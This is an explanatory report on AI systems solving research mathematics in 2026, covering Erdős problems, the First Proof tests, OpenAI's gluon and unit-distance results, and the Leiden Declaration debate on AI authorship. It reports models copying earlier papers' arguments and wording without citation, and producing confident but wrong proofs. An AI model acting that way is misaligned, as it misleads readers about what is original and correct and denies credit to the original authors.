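| Autonomous resolution | Gave the first known correct solution | 2 |
| Partial AI solution | Gave the first known answer to one part of a problem | 3 |
| Independent rediscovery | Devised a solution that people later found in the literature | 3 |
| Literature identification | Located a published solution | 5 |

On Tao's advice, the team also reported its failures. Mathematicians definitively judged 200 candidate solutions and found 137 of them wrong. Another 50 were technically correct but answered a misread or badly stated version of the question. The remaining 13 took the longest to assess because the team had to check whether anyone had already solved the problems. The team at one point counted nine new solutions, but cut the number to five as it found earlier work. Feng and colleagues call five an upper bound. They searched the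 agent's logs for signs of copying but could not exclude "subconscious plagiarism", their term for a model reproducing an argument from its training data without credit. Their experts judged none of the five solutions substantial enough for a research paper.

The team had held back its results until it finished these checks, and in the meantime other people solved some of the same problems, including Problem 397. Feng and colleagues could have used their logs to show they had solved it first, but they gave up the claim to priority. The problem later turned out to be a variant of a question from a 2012 Chinese Olympiad selection test.

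Categories still leave room for judgement. When GPT-5.2 Pro solved Problem 281 in January 2026, Tao called it "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of AI solving an open problem, as reported in The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. An earlier solution was later found, though Tao judged the AI's proof "rather different". Feng and colleagues list the problem among autonomous AI solutions and elsewhere describe the result as redundant with the literature. Both descriptions are reasonable, since the AI produced a new proof of a known theorem. Bloom (2026) has said that even whether a problem counts as "solved" is partly a matter of taste, for instance when a proof covers all sufficiently large numbers but not the small ones.

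Willems reports in *Erdős problems in the AI era* that by 17 October 2026 the site listed 1,221 problems, 576 of them resolved. A year earlier, about 420 of 1,105 had been resolved. These totals do not measure what AI has done, because they include work done without AI and rediscovered old solutions. They also leave out failed attempts. The Decoder reported that in January 2026 the AI attempts on Erdős problems recorded in a separate database had a success rate of only one or two percent. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that hobbyists and undergraduates using public models had produced most of the new results, at least until OpenAI's unit-distance result in May 2026.

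Bloom later helped the research group Epoch AI build a benchmark from 68 of the more significant problems, all open in August 2026. Its paper, *FrontierMath Erdős*, warns that experts may need time to tell a significant new idea from repackaged existing work. Epoch AI (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 now have solutions, again including those found without AI.

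## Outside tests and outside reviewers, January to May 2026

The Erdős problems had been a poor test of AI because a problem listed as open on the website might already have been solved in a forgotten paper. In February 2026, a group of mathematicians instead tried questions they had solved themselves but whose answers they had never published. Between February and May, OpenAI also announced two results of its own, a physics formula and a geometry proof. Academics were co-authors on the physics result, but they only reviewed the geometry proof, and OpenAI alone signed that paper.

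### First Proof

A group of eleven, including the Fields medallist Martin Hairer, started a project called First Proof. Their paper, *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), set out ten questions from their own research, in fields from algebraic topology to numerical linear algebra. They had a proof of each, roughly five pages long at most, and posted the proofs online in encrypted form. They published the questions on 5 February and promised to release the answers on 13 February, which gave everyone else about a week to solve them.

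Most of the questions were lemmas, smaller results used to prove a main theorem, and many would not have been enough for a paper by themselves. The AI systems could search the internet. The group wanted to know what AI could do "without an expert in the loop" and asked participants to share complete transcripts. It set no grading scheme and said that ten questions were too few for a benchmark. It took no funding, and none of its members worked for or advised an AI company.

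Keeping the material private was difficult. To find suitable questions, the mathematicians had to try them on the companies' own models, and Google kept the chats for 3 days and OpenAI for 30, even with data sharing switched off. Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* reported that a proof nearly identical to the one for question 9 was already online, and that an archived copy of Hairer's website contained a sketch for question 1, which the models still failed.

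In the group's own tests, publicly available models wrote a confident proof for every question, but only those for questions 9 and 10 were correct. OpenAI posted an internal model's attempts at all ten questions at 12:00 a.m. Pacific time on 14 February, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that six had "a high chance of being correct". Mathematicians soon pointed to possible gaps in at least one of the six. On 20 February, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) cut the number to five (questions 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10) and conceded that the answer to question 2 was probably wrong.

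It is hard to say how much of this the model did alone. It was still in training that week, and OpenAI's researchers queried successive versions. They sometimes suggested retrying a strategy that had looked promising, and after hearing from experts they asked the model to expand or clarify parts of some proofs. For some questions they chose the best of several attempts. OpenAI admitted that the process was "not as clean as we would like". According to The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research*, the researchers had not kept clear records of the transcripts. They later described a prompting method meant to work without human suggestions, but had tried it on only one of the proofs.

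*The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, a post in the newsletter Silicon Reckoner, called this human input "strictly against the rules of the project". The project did aim to test AI on its own, but the organisers later wrote that they had not enforced any rules on how people engaged with the questions. The missing transcripts were a bigger problem, because they would have been outsiders' best evidence of how much the researchers helped.

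Other entrants reported successes. Google's Aletheia agent, which had worked through the Erdős problems in December, solved six of the ten problems, according to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026). Armstrong, Kempe and Munos, in *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches*, reported two solutions that they were still auditing. But Scientific American called most of the submissions "very convincing nonsense", and it took expertise to tell them from real proofs. Aletheia, for example, gave two answers to question 7, one valid and one not. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes an automated checker that failed to approve the valid one in three runs. The proof relied on an assumption that specialists in the area leave unstated, and the checker did better once the researchers supplied it, along with a sketch of the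 solution.

Nobody graded this first batch officially. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* says the models solved over half the problems "with varying levels of autonomy". The safest figures are two problems solved by public models with a single attempt each, and five or six by the internal systems of OpenAI and Google. OpenAI's higher figure may have come from a better model, repeated attempts or human selection, and the surviving records don't show how much each contributed.

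Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues took over the testing for the second batch and published the results on 10 June in *First Proof Second Batch* (2026).

| | First batch, February 2026 | Second batch, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the AI systems | The participants | The organisers |
| Models allowed | Any, including internal models | Only models open to the public by 28 May |
| Human help during the test | Unknown | Almost certainly none |
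| Grading | Informal online discussion | About 30 expert referees, who did not know which system had written each proof |

Only OpenAI and three university teams accepted these terms. OpenAI entered ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the university teams entered programs that call public models many times and use some of them to check the others' work. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a proof that needed at most minor revisions. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* credits ChatGPT with solving four or five problems and the best of the university teams' programs with six or seven. The counts are ranges because some proofs were borderline.

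The referees also found that some solutions failed to credit earlier work. Richard Schwartz, who contributed Problem 2, had published a closely similar theorem about paper Möbius bands in 2025. Several AI solutions borrowed phrasing from his paper, in places line by line, and reused its terminology and labels without citing it. Abouzaid and colleagues thought that a human who submitted such a solution would have faced a charge of plagiarism. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Nature that the lack of citations was "egregious". But the grading rules did not let referees rate a correct, comprehensible proof below "minor revisions" for bad citation, so a solution could pass even if it took its main ideas from a paper it did not cite.

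The stricter rules excluded internal models, so the organisers could not test the systems behind the companies' largest announcements. The organisers took no money for the first batch but later accepted unrestricted donations from Anthropic and OpenAI, which they did not use to pay the editorial board. They planned a third batch for August to October.

### A physics preprint signed on a company's behalf

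On 13 February, the day the First Proof answers were due, OpenAI announced a result about gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists use quantities called scattering amplitudes to calculate the probability of each outcome of a particle collision. Each gluon has one of two spin orientations, called positive and negative helicity. According to a textbook argument, the amplitude is zero in the simplest approximation if exactly one gluon has negative helicity and the rest have positive helicity.

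Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026), in *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, found an exception. The argument breaks down when the gluons' momenta line up in a special way, which the authors call the half-collinear regime. This alignment can occur in a mathematical version of spacetime with two time dimensions, which theorists use to study the structure of such formulas, but not for real momenta in ordinary spacetime.

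The human authors first worked out the amplitudes by hand for up to six gluons, and the six-gluon expression had 32 terms. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified these expressions for one part of the half-collinear regime, found a pattern and conjectured a formula for any number of gluons. An internal OpenAI model then spent about 12 hours on the problem, arrived at the same formula and proved it. The authors checked the formula by hand against a standard recursion relation, which builds large amplitudes from smaller ones, and against several properties that a correct formula must have.

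OpenAI titled its announcement *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026). The line under the headline more accurately credited GPT-5.2 with proposing the formula, an internal model with proving it and the authors with verifying it. The word "derives" gave one commercial product the credit for work that the physicists and the internal model had shared in. Outsiders could not rerun the internal model, but the preprint includes a proof that physicists can follow. In March, OpenAI wrote in *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* (2026) that researchers had "used GPT‑5.2 Pro to help find" a related result. Similar wording would have suited the announcement of the gluon paper.

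The preprint's last author is "Kevin Weil on behalf of OpenAI". Weil is the vice president whose October 2025 post misdescribed the ten Erdős solutions. The other four authors are physicists at universities and research institutes. The byline acknowledges the company's part while still naming a person to answer for the paper. But the preprint describes only the models' role and does not state what each author contributed, so readers cannot tell whether Weil would meet ICMJE's first criterion.

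The academics were collaborators, so their checks were not an independent review. Alexandru Lupsasca worked for both Vanderbilt University and OpenAI and wrote the company's announcement. Andrew Strominger of Harvard University thanked OpenAI for its hospitality during the final stage of the project. The company also quoted praise from two physicists outside the author list, but one of them, Nima Arkani-Hamed, appears in the preprint's acknowledgments for useful discussions. Arkani-Hamed also said that finding simple formulas had long seemed like a task computers might automate, and that this example suited AI tools especially well.

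Anthropic, a competitor, called the result "genuinely new" in *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) and asked how far the method would generalise. Physicists have since treated the result as a special case. *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (2026) still explains why these amplitudes generally vanish for more than three particles, and cites the new work for the half-collinear exception.

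### The unit-distance proof and its reviewers

If you place *n* points on a flat surface, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? A row of evenly spaced points gives *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. In 1946 Erdős found a rescaled grid that gives slightly more pairs, *n* raised to a power that is just above 1 and falls towards 1 as *n* grows. He conjectured that no arrangement could give substantially more, and eventually offered $500 for a proof or disproof.

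On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal general-purpose model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many *n*, there is an arrangement with at least *n* to the power 1 + δ pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. A month earlier, Bloom had put the problem on a list of the top ten Erdős problems, partly to show that not all of them were trivial.

Erdős's grid works because some whole numbers are the sum of two squares in many different ways. Dividing all the coordinates by the square root of such a number puts many pairs of grid points exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians can treat the grid points as Gaussian integers, numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *i* is the square root of −1. The new proof replaces these with integers from a sequence of ever larger number systems called number fields.

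Each of these fields contains many numbers of absolute value 1. The proof takes a bounded set of points from the field and maps them to the plane. Two points that differ by one of these numbers are one unit apart. As the fields grow, the number of such differences increases fast enough to give more unit distances than Erdős's grid. Theorems that Golod and Shafarevich published in the 1960s show that fields with the right properties exist.

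OpenAI asked outside mathematicians to check the proof before announcing anything. Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney approached Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto because he knew the relevant number theory. Sellke and Sawhney had run the Erdős literature searches the previous autumn, and both were now at OpenAI. Timothy Gowers heard about the result from Bubeck on a video call, misunderstood it as a proof of the conjecture, and spent the evening wondering whether mathematicians would soon have nothing left to do. He learned of his mistake the next morning from an email to all the reviewers.

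Nine reviewers wrote a companion paper, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), which came out with the announcement. It gives a shorter proof that they had verified themselves, followed by a signed comment from each. Noga Alon and Bloom could judge the importance of the problem, while number theorists such as Melanie Matchett Wood had never heard of it but could follow the argument. Gowers said that the original paper deserved acceptance by the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, but admitted that he lacked the background to assess it in detail.

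Neither OpenAI nor the reviewers said how long the checking took. The companion paper cites a web page accessed on 9 May, eleven days before the announcement, and Litt mentions spending a weekend on possible improvements after becoming convinced the proof was correct. The reviewers therefore probably had between several days and two weeks, which was enough for a short proof. Victor Wang, another reviewer, wrote that checking had gone smoothly because the complete argument fitted into a few pages, and that people might have been less willing to check a longer one.

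The reviewers also improved the result. Will Sawin of Princeton saw that the construction needed only one prime number where the AI had used many. The version in the companion paper gives a δ of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Sawin raised this to 0.014 in a separate paper, *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026).

Later work has confirmed the proof without relying on anyone's judgement of the argument. *Beyond the Library* (2026) reports a Lean version of 14,831 lines and cites a separate group's Lean version of about 33,000 lines. Both versions assume the same two results from earlier literature.

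### Earlier ideas and unreported failures

According to the companion paper's abstract, the argument "relies crucially" on ideas that can be traced, at least in retrospect, to three groups of mathematicians. They are Golod and Shafarevich; Ellenberg and Venkatesh, who had used a similar counting argument to find special elements in number fields; and Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna, who had built towers of fields with even stronger properties than the proof needed. A new ingredient was to let the fields grow without limit. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the reviewers, had once tried to build a counterexample from number fields. He had thought of letting them grow this way but found it too intimidating to pursue.

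Wood complained that OpenAI's paper did not properly cite this history. Wood wrote that if a human had left out such references, colleagues would assume the person had found the ideas independently, without knowing the earlier work. They cannot assume this about a model that is "in some sense 'familiar' with all the previous work". Wang thought the model's reasoning probably showed it had used the papers by Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna, and asked whether the three had expected an AI company to profit from their work. But Lance Fortnow thought OpenAI's paper had "a healthy references section". Wood's complaint is more specific and carries more weight, because a paper can have plenty of references and still omit the closest ones.

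Wood also noted that the announcement did not show how often AI had claimed a proof and been wrong. OpenAI said it had run the model on "a collection of Erdős problems", but did not say how many attempts it made on them. It did publish its models' success rate on the unit-distance problem with different amounts of computing. This helps show how repeatable that success was, but not how many other problems the model failed to solve.

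Outside reviewers established that the proof was correct, explained it to other mathematicians and connected it with earlier work. They did not control the choice of reviewers, the release date or the wording of the announcement. OpenAI published only an abridged version of the model's reasoning, and nobody outside the company could run the model. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) reports that another team later reached the central idea of the construction using Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access. This makes it more plausible that a model could find the proof by itself, though the team used a different system and tried this after the answer was public.

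The reviewers were still free to criticise the company. Their acknowledgements mention no money from OpenAI, and the announcement linked to the companion paper, which included Wood's and Wang's objections. But OpenAI quoted only praise in the main text of the announcement, including Gowers's phrase "a milestone in AI mathematics". Someone who read only that text would not have learned that a reviewer thought the paper failed to credit earlier work properly.

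### "OpenAI" as sole author

OpenAI put only its own name on the technical paper, although people had done some of the work. According to a footnote by Alon and colleagues, the model produced the mathematics in one attempt, and people then improved the write-up using Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. When a post on the Computational Complexity blog named the OpenAI researchers who had prompted the model and checked the proof, Bubeck contacted Fortnow, who also writes for the blog. Bubeck argued that the proof was the whole company's achievement and that it was wrong to single out the people "at the end of the funnel".

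Fortnow agreed about this paper, but on 27 May objected to the practice as a general model. Fortnow asked what would happen if Sawin's improvement and the original proof were combined into a single paper, as often happens when someone quickly strengthens a new result. The author line might then have to read "Sawin and OpenAI". Fortnow also thought that OpenAI's claim to authorship should end once it releases a model, so that a mathematician who then solves a problem with it, even with a single prompt, should disclose the model's role but need not add OpenAI as an author.

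Some of Fortnow's readers were harsher. One called the company's reason for leaving out names an excuse, and suspected "deceptive marketing" before a stock market listing. Another thought whoever wrote the prompt should be the author, and someone replied that, according to the paper, an AI had written the prompt too. A third pointed out that Anthropic had just announced its own disproof, with its model Claude as the author.

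Bubeck had a fair point about credit, since hundreds of people may have helped build the model and the few who happened to type the prompt did not find the proof. The ATLAS-style author list that Fortnow wanted, with a corresponding author, would have met that concern while naming everyone. Nine outside experts vouched for the mathematics, but they had not written OpenAI's paper and could not correct its references. Because only a company was listed as the author, no named person was responsible for correcting them.

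## The Leiden Declaration of June 2026 and the dispute over who is the author

On 2 June 2026, less than two weeks after OpenAI published the unit-distance proof under the company's name alone, 16 researchers published the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics. They wanted credit and responsibility for mathematical results to belong only to people. The group had been working on the text since the previous autumn, so the Declaration was not a reply to OpenAI. But because the unit-distance paper had no obvious human author, it soon became the standard example in arguments about the Declaration.

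### How the Declaration was made

The Leiden Declaration began at a conference at Leiden University's Lorentz Center in September 2025. According to the Leiden Declaration (2026), about 60 people from 10 countries attended. They included mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers and historians, and some had worked in industry or government. Jim Portegies, a mathematician at Eindhoven University of Technology, then convened a working group of 16 people, who came from 15 universities according to Leiden University (2026). The group took eight months to write the 11-page declaration. Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist in the group, recalls more debate than in any other writing project of that length in Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*.

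More than 130 people had signed the Declaration by the day of publication, according to Gizmodo's *A New Declaration Warns AI Could Threaten the Foundations of Mathematics*. The International Mathematical Union (IMU), the field's worldwide organisation, endorsed it, as did the Royal Dutch Mathematical Society, an institute for computer-aided reasoning at Carnegie Mellon University, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's main library of formal mathematics. Terence Tao backed it in a public lecture at the IMU's congress in Philadelphia in July. By late November it had 4,445 signatures, some from people outside mathematics. Abdel-Hameed Nawar of Cairo University, who works in economics and political science, used the comment box to urge the American associations in those fields to adopt similar standards.

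Hardly anyone from the large AI companies signed. Michael Harris of Columbia University, a member of the working group, reported in his newsletter Silicon Reckoner (*Mathematics is not rational, really!*) that as of 31 July no signatory gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft or Amazon as an affiliation. Google DeepMind appeared only as the second affiliation of Jarod Alper, another member of the group. Several people from the start-up Axiom Math had signed, and one from Harmonic.

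A signature on the declaration is weak evidence that the signer supports any particular sentence in it. Harris expected most people to agree with the text "for the most part", and at least one prominent mathematician signed despite rejecting the rule on authorship.

### What the Declaration asks for

The working group wrote that "Credit and responsibility continue to belong to humans within the mathematical community" and that nobody should give either to automated systems, which rules out listing a model as an author. The Declaration also appears to rule out listing a company, since it places responsibility "exclusively with the human authors", but it does not discuss corporate authorship directly. This responsibility covers the correctness of the arguments and the completeness and accuracy of the citations.

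Because models often leave out their sources, the rule on attribution requires anyone who uses a model to look for the work that made the result possible. If the search fails, authors should say so in the paper. Older codes did not ask authors to admit that they might have missed something. The admission alerts readers that an uncited source may exist, so someone who recognises an idea can supply the reference.

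Authors should also include a section on the tools and computing resources they used, including proof assistants and other mathematical software as well as language models. The group left its exact form open because journals were still working out their own rules.

Press releases and blog posts may accompany a result, but they can't replace peer review or the scrutiny of other mathematicians. The group complained that companies announce results on "market timelines", often without a paper, and play down the earlier human work. The unit-distance announcement avoided part of this criticism because it came with a paper and the reviewers' comments.

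The recommendations on commercial AI are the weakest part of the Declaration. The group called on "collaborations between mathematicians and industry" to meet at least the standards that mathematicians expect of one another, and to let employees and contributors speak openly about company policy. It also admitted that mathematicians have no recognised role in corporate decisions. The group did not ask a company to warn researchers before it announces a solution to their problem, or to report how many other problems its model failed to solve. Mathematicians took up both questions later in the year.

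### Credit for whoever answers for errors

The main argument for human authors is that credit and responsibility should go together. David Holmes of Leiden University, another member of the working group, told *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, that an author traditionally does several jobs at once. The author had the idea, wrote the text, would be embarrassed by a mistake, could answer further questions, and expects colleagues to judge their ability by the paper. Holmes said that a language model cannot do all of this.

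A reader commenting on Silicon Reckoner argues that holding someone accountable only makes sense if it can make a difference to them. A mathematician who signs a false theorem loses standing and will probably check the next proof more carefully, but blaming a program has no comparable effect. On this view, whoever wants credit for a paper's good points must also accept the blame for its bad ones. ACM's rules rest on the same idea. Bjerre (2026) applies it to writing more broadly in *AI Does Not Necessarily Subtract From Human Authorship*, defining the author as the person who can answer for a text, even if that person was not its only source.

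Timothy Gowers, who reviewed the unit-distance proof, attended the Leiden conference but did not sign the Declaration. He wrote in *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration* that it had done a lot of good and that he agreed with almost all of its recommendations to individual mathematicians, but not with the passage on human authorship. He imagined an AI that reads the literature, finds problems, solves them and writes formal proofs of its solutions, leaving nothing for a person to take credit or responsibility for. He thought people might come to accept theorems without names, as they accept that most stars have none.

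This example assumes that authors are responsible only for correctness. They are also responsible for their citations, and Lean would not have detected the ones that Melanie Matchett Wood found missing from the unit-distance paper. Even if an AI eventually learns to cite properly, someone whose work it overlooked would still need to contact a person with the authority to change the paper.

Gowers's argument about credit is stronger. Being willing to answer for a proof doesn't mean that you found it, or even that you did much work. Suppose Person A gets a model to solve an important problem with a single prompt, and a computer confirms the solution. Person B then works through it and explains it to other mathematicians. Gowers would give Person B most of the credit, as the kind of gratitude people feel towards someone who has written a very good textbook. He admitted that AI might also become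 better than people at explaining.

This proposal comes from a fear that mathematicians will stop putting in the years it takes to become experts. The literature could then grow enormously while fewer people understood any of it. Gowers would rather protect that understanding than the ownership of results, but careers still depend on ownership. Bachman pointed out in *The Leiden Declaration* that a theorem may take years to prove and bring its author no direct reward except one line on a CV. Jobs, grants and promotion then depend on other people crediting the work. Gowers, who acknowledged having benefited hugely from the present system, can give up some of that credit without harming their own career, but a postdoc can't until hiring committees reward explanation.

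### Whether it would be false to name people

On 1 August, OpenAI announced ten new results in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* rejects "claiming human authorship for a proof generated entirely by an AI system", saying this would misrepresent both the system's contribution and real human intellectual work. OpenAI employees had helped prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs, and the company took responsibility for their correctness. It also expressed "deep respect and understanding" for people worried about AI's effect on mathematics, including the Declaration's signatories.

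Much of this is right. If an employee signed such a proof as its author, readers would wrongly believe that the employee had devised the argument. Gowers also thought that nobody should credit a human with the unit-distance solution.

However, this justifies only leaving people off the author line, not listing OpenAI there, since the company did not devise the arguments either. A spokesperson later gave Quanta Magazine a different reason, saying that one paper named no individuals because it was "the result of work from everyone at OpenAI". So the company has argued both that no human produced the proof and that all of its staff did. These claims can both be true if the staff built the model and the model found the proof, but then OpenAI could list the staff, as Lance Fortnow had suggested in May.

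According to Silicon Reckoner, one member of the Leiden working group told Harris that it was "very clever and extremely political" of OpenAI's team to take "all responsibility and no credit". The company still gets publicity from its name on the paper. No particular employee has to defend the argument, so a mathematician who can't follow a step doesn't know whom to ask, or whether anyone at the company understands it. The promise is also narrower than the Declaration requires, because OpenAI accepted responsibility for correctness but did not mention citations.

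There are good reasons to hold a company responsible as well, since it has money and legal standing and can correct a paper after the people who prepared it have left. The reader quoted earlier would hold people accountable first, and then the organisations that support them, including companies. A corporate author with a named contact would make both a person and a company accountable. OpenAI had already done something like this in February, when it signed the gluon preprint "Kevin Weil on behalf of OpenAI".

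Harris pointed out that several of the ten results belong to theoretical computer science, so OpenAI would have to name human authors before any ACM journal could accept them. The company can ignore the rule as long as it publishes only on its own website.

### Authorship as a political choice

Harris thinks neither side can win this dispute by analysing the concept of an author. In the Silicon Reckoner post, published the same day as OpenAI's statement, Harris called the author a social convention, following the philosopher Michel Foucault. The decision to admit only humans is "political" in the sense that it expresses what a community values and how it wants to organise itself. Harris wants mathematics to remain a human practice and so supports the rule.

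Particle physics provides his best evidence. In 1988 the team behind the SLD detector at Stanford decided to list every physicist in the collaboration as an author on its physics papers, and to include the engineers on the first one. In 1994 the team behind DØ, a detector at Fermilab near Chicago, required authors to spend twelve hours a week on a varied list of activities connected with the experiment. The physicists had to decide whose labour to recognise, and they chose a rule they could apply, even though the number twelve couldn't be derived from any theory of authorship.

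An obvious objection is that if readers take a name on a proof to mean "I found this", signing a model's proof misleads them, whatever the community's values are. Harris can answer that the meaning of a name also depends on convention. Nobody thinks that each of the thousands of ATLAS authors personally discovered the Higgs boson. Mathematicians could agree that signing a paper means "I answer for this", and require a clear statement of what the model did. Human-only authorship would then be honest, but it would mean much less than it does now, and hiring committees would have to stop treating a signed theorem as proof of ability.

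Harris also offered his own test, that an author must intend to be one. If a pile of blocks fell over and happened to spell out a proof, the pile would not be the author. The comparison is weak, since blocks fall at random, whereas a model produces a proof in response to a request. The test is also hard to apply. Anthropic wrote in August that Claude had "volunteered" to write up its findings as a paper. People who disagree about AI authorship will also disagree about whether such an offer shows intent, and a company's description of its own product won't persuade the doubters.

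A second comparison is with the gas leak at Bhopal in India. Courts spent decades deciding who was responsible for the deaths and injuries, and nobody suggested that the tank was responsible. This is a good argument against holding a model responsible. But a company, Union Carbide, owned the tank, so the example also supports the idea that a company can be held responsible for what its equipment does. It doesn't help decide who deserves credit for a discovery.

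Bachman raised a problem for anyone who wants author lines to recognise human labour. Mathematicians normally cite only the papers they use directly. As AI proofs build on earlier AI proofs, the people whose ideas lie several steps back will disappear from the references even if every company cites correctly, and naming a human on the newest paper won't credit them. Bachman thought faster progress might require accepting this loss. Someone unwilling to accept it should probably worry more about citation practices than about the author line.

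### AI as a co-author, or no author at all

Geordie Williamson, a mathematician at the University of Sydney, signed the Declaration and supported several of its points "unreservedly". But he added in his comment on its *Signatories* page, without explaining why, that it is "already (!) unrealistic to only allow human authorship". A reader of Silicon Reckoner likewise saw no reason to require human authors for OpenAI's ten results and called the requirement obsolete. Thomas Hales, who proved the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres, gave the authorship rule as a reason for not signing and told Harris that an AI was the legitimate author of the unit-distance result.

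The rule is realistic in that journals enforce it and most mathematicians comply, but it is no longer realistic to assume that some person always did enough of the work to qualify as an author. One proposed solution is to list the AI as a co-author and leave the responsibility with the humans. As a reader of Silicon Reckoner argued, ACM already makes every author responsible for the whole paper, so the human authors would have to answer for the AI's part anyway. Doron Zeilberger's papers with the computer Shalosh B. Ekhad have worked this way for decades.

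A disclosure statement can specify which model supplied which step, which is more precise than co-authorship, though co-authorship would show readers at a glance that a model made a major contribution. A model also has no career that could benefit from the credit. The main beneficiary would be the company that sells it, whose product name would appear on the author lines of other people's papers. Co-authorship would still require at least one human who can honestly take responsibility, so adding a model to the author line doesn't help if nobody understands the proof.

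The philosopher Sven Nyholm, of LMU Munich, accepts that some texts will have no author. In an interview with Miller (2026), *AI ethicist Sven Nyholm discusses authorship, consciousness, and governing smart machines*, Nyholm argued that the less a person does, the weaker their claim to authorship becomes. Nyholm also thinks it makes little sense to regard an AI as an author, so the claim does not pass to the AI.

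A paper without an author still needs someone to look after it, and several people have proposed a role for that person. *Human slop, AI criticism, and schmauthorship* (Earp, 2026) uses "schmauthorship" for Earp's own relation to a blog post that Claude had mostly written, and compares the role to editing. Hexagon, a new preprint server for mathematics, requires a person to take responsibility for each paper, often under the label "Contributed by". According to Quanta Magazine, contributors must also disclose how much of the text an AI wrote and how much of it they understand.

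Hexagon's "Contributed by" label addresses the best points on both sides. Contributors do not claim to have found the proof, which answers OpenAI's worry, and readers know whom to contact, as the Declaration's supporters wanted. But no one yet knows how much credit the label deserves. A researcher with ten "Contributed by" papers may have written a great deal of careful explanation or only typed ten prompts, and a hiring committee would have to read the disclosures to find out.

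### How companies and academics sign

The three largest AI labs follow different practices. OpenAI has named no human author on any mathematical result it has posted since the unit-distance proof in May, including the hundreds of papers it released in October, as Quanta Magazine reported on 24 November. Google DeepMind still names human authors. In October, dozens of its researchers published a paper in *Science* with academic co-authors.

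In August, Anthropic announced a result about the Riemann zeta function, which mathematicians use to study prime numbers, and linked to "Claude's paper", which lists Claude as the author. Anthropic wrote that two staff mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, had examined the work to understand it and relate it to earlier results, and that another employee, Eric Easley, had worked with Claude on a Lean version. An outside mathematician with a question could therefore find a likely person to ask from the announcement, though not from the author line. On 13 August, Anthropic replaced the paper with a version that Claude had revised. Somebody at the company must have decided to publish the revision, but the author line does not show who.

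Anthropic's practice is not uniform either. In November, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in his own name and wrote that he had found it "working with Claude" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*). The result seems to have needed Alpöge's expertise, so his claim to authorship is much stronger than it would be for a proof from a single prompt. But the proof runs to more than 250,000 pages, and experts told Quanta Magazine that they could not make sense of his outline of the argument. They took the proof seriously because of the Lean code. Even a human author who contributed ideas may therefore be unable to explain the whole proof to colleagues.

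Bachman anticipated this in June, when he imagined a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis too long for anyone to read in a lifetime and complained that the Declaration gave no guidance on what to do with one. The working group had suggested that societies might require human descriptions of the central arguments in automated proofs. That would be a reasonable condition for Alpöge's proof, if someone can write such a description.

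Academics mostly list only themselves as authors and disclose the model they used. About half of all new mathematics papers now report some contribution from AI. Johannes Schmitt of ETH Zurich, another member of the Leiden group, says the true share is probably higher because some authors hide their use of AI. Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, wants journals and conferences to require detailed disclosure. The essay begins with an example, in which Kretschmer reports using GPT-5.6 Sol to find and check facts, recall forgotten words and help with the bibliography, but writing all the text without it. Unlike "We used AI tools", a statement this specific lets the reader judge the author's share.

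### An invented example with a thousand agents

Suppose a professor publishes an open problem. A few years later, an engineer at an AI lab gives it to a thousand agents, all copies of one model, which work in parallel and can read one another's notes. They produce a proof that depends on a lemma from another mathematician's paper. A postdoc at a university then spends a month understanding the proof and rewrites it for publication.

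| Rule or practice | Author line | Treatment of the others |
|---|---|---|
| ACM | The postdoc, if rewriting the proof counts as a substantial intellectual contribution; the engineer, if designing the search does | The paper cites the problem and the lemma and describes the AI's role |
| Leiden Declaration | One or more people, but the text does not settle which | The paper cites the sources it can find and discloses the model |
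| OpenAI's practice | The lab | The engineer and the postdoc go unnamed on the author line |
| Anthropic's practice | The model | The lab may describe people's roles in its announcement |
| Google DeepMind's practice | The engineer and colleagues, plus the postdoc if they worked together | The paper describes the model as part of the method |
| AI as co-author | The model and the postdoc | The postdoc answers for the whole paper |
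| Hexagon | "Contributed by" the postdoc | The postdoc discloses how much the AI wrote and how much they understand |

Publishing the problem does not make the professor an author under any of these rules. The professor would be an author if they had joined the project and, for example, helped the engineer find a version that the agents could solve. The mathematician who proved the lemma should be cited in every case, but that can happen only if somebody recognises where the lemma came from.

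The example also shows that people who would put the same names on the paper can still disagree widely about credit. Gowers would give most of it to the postdoc, for making the proof understandable. Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, would first subtract everything that standard AI tools could reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. A model could probably have done much of the rewriting, so under Guo's rule the postdoc might get little except recognition for taking responsibility. The professor would do better, because Guo counts choosing a problem as a contribution that deserves human credit.

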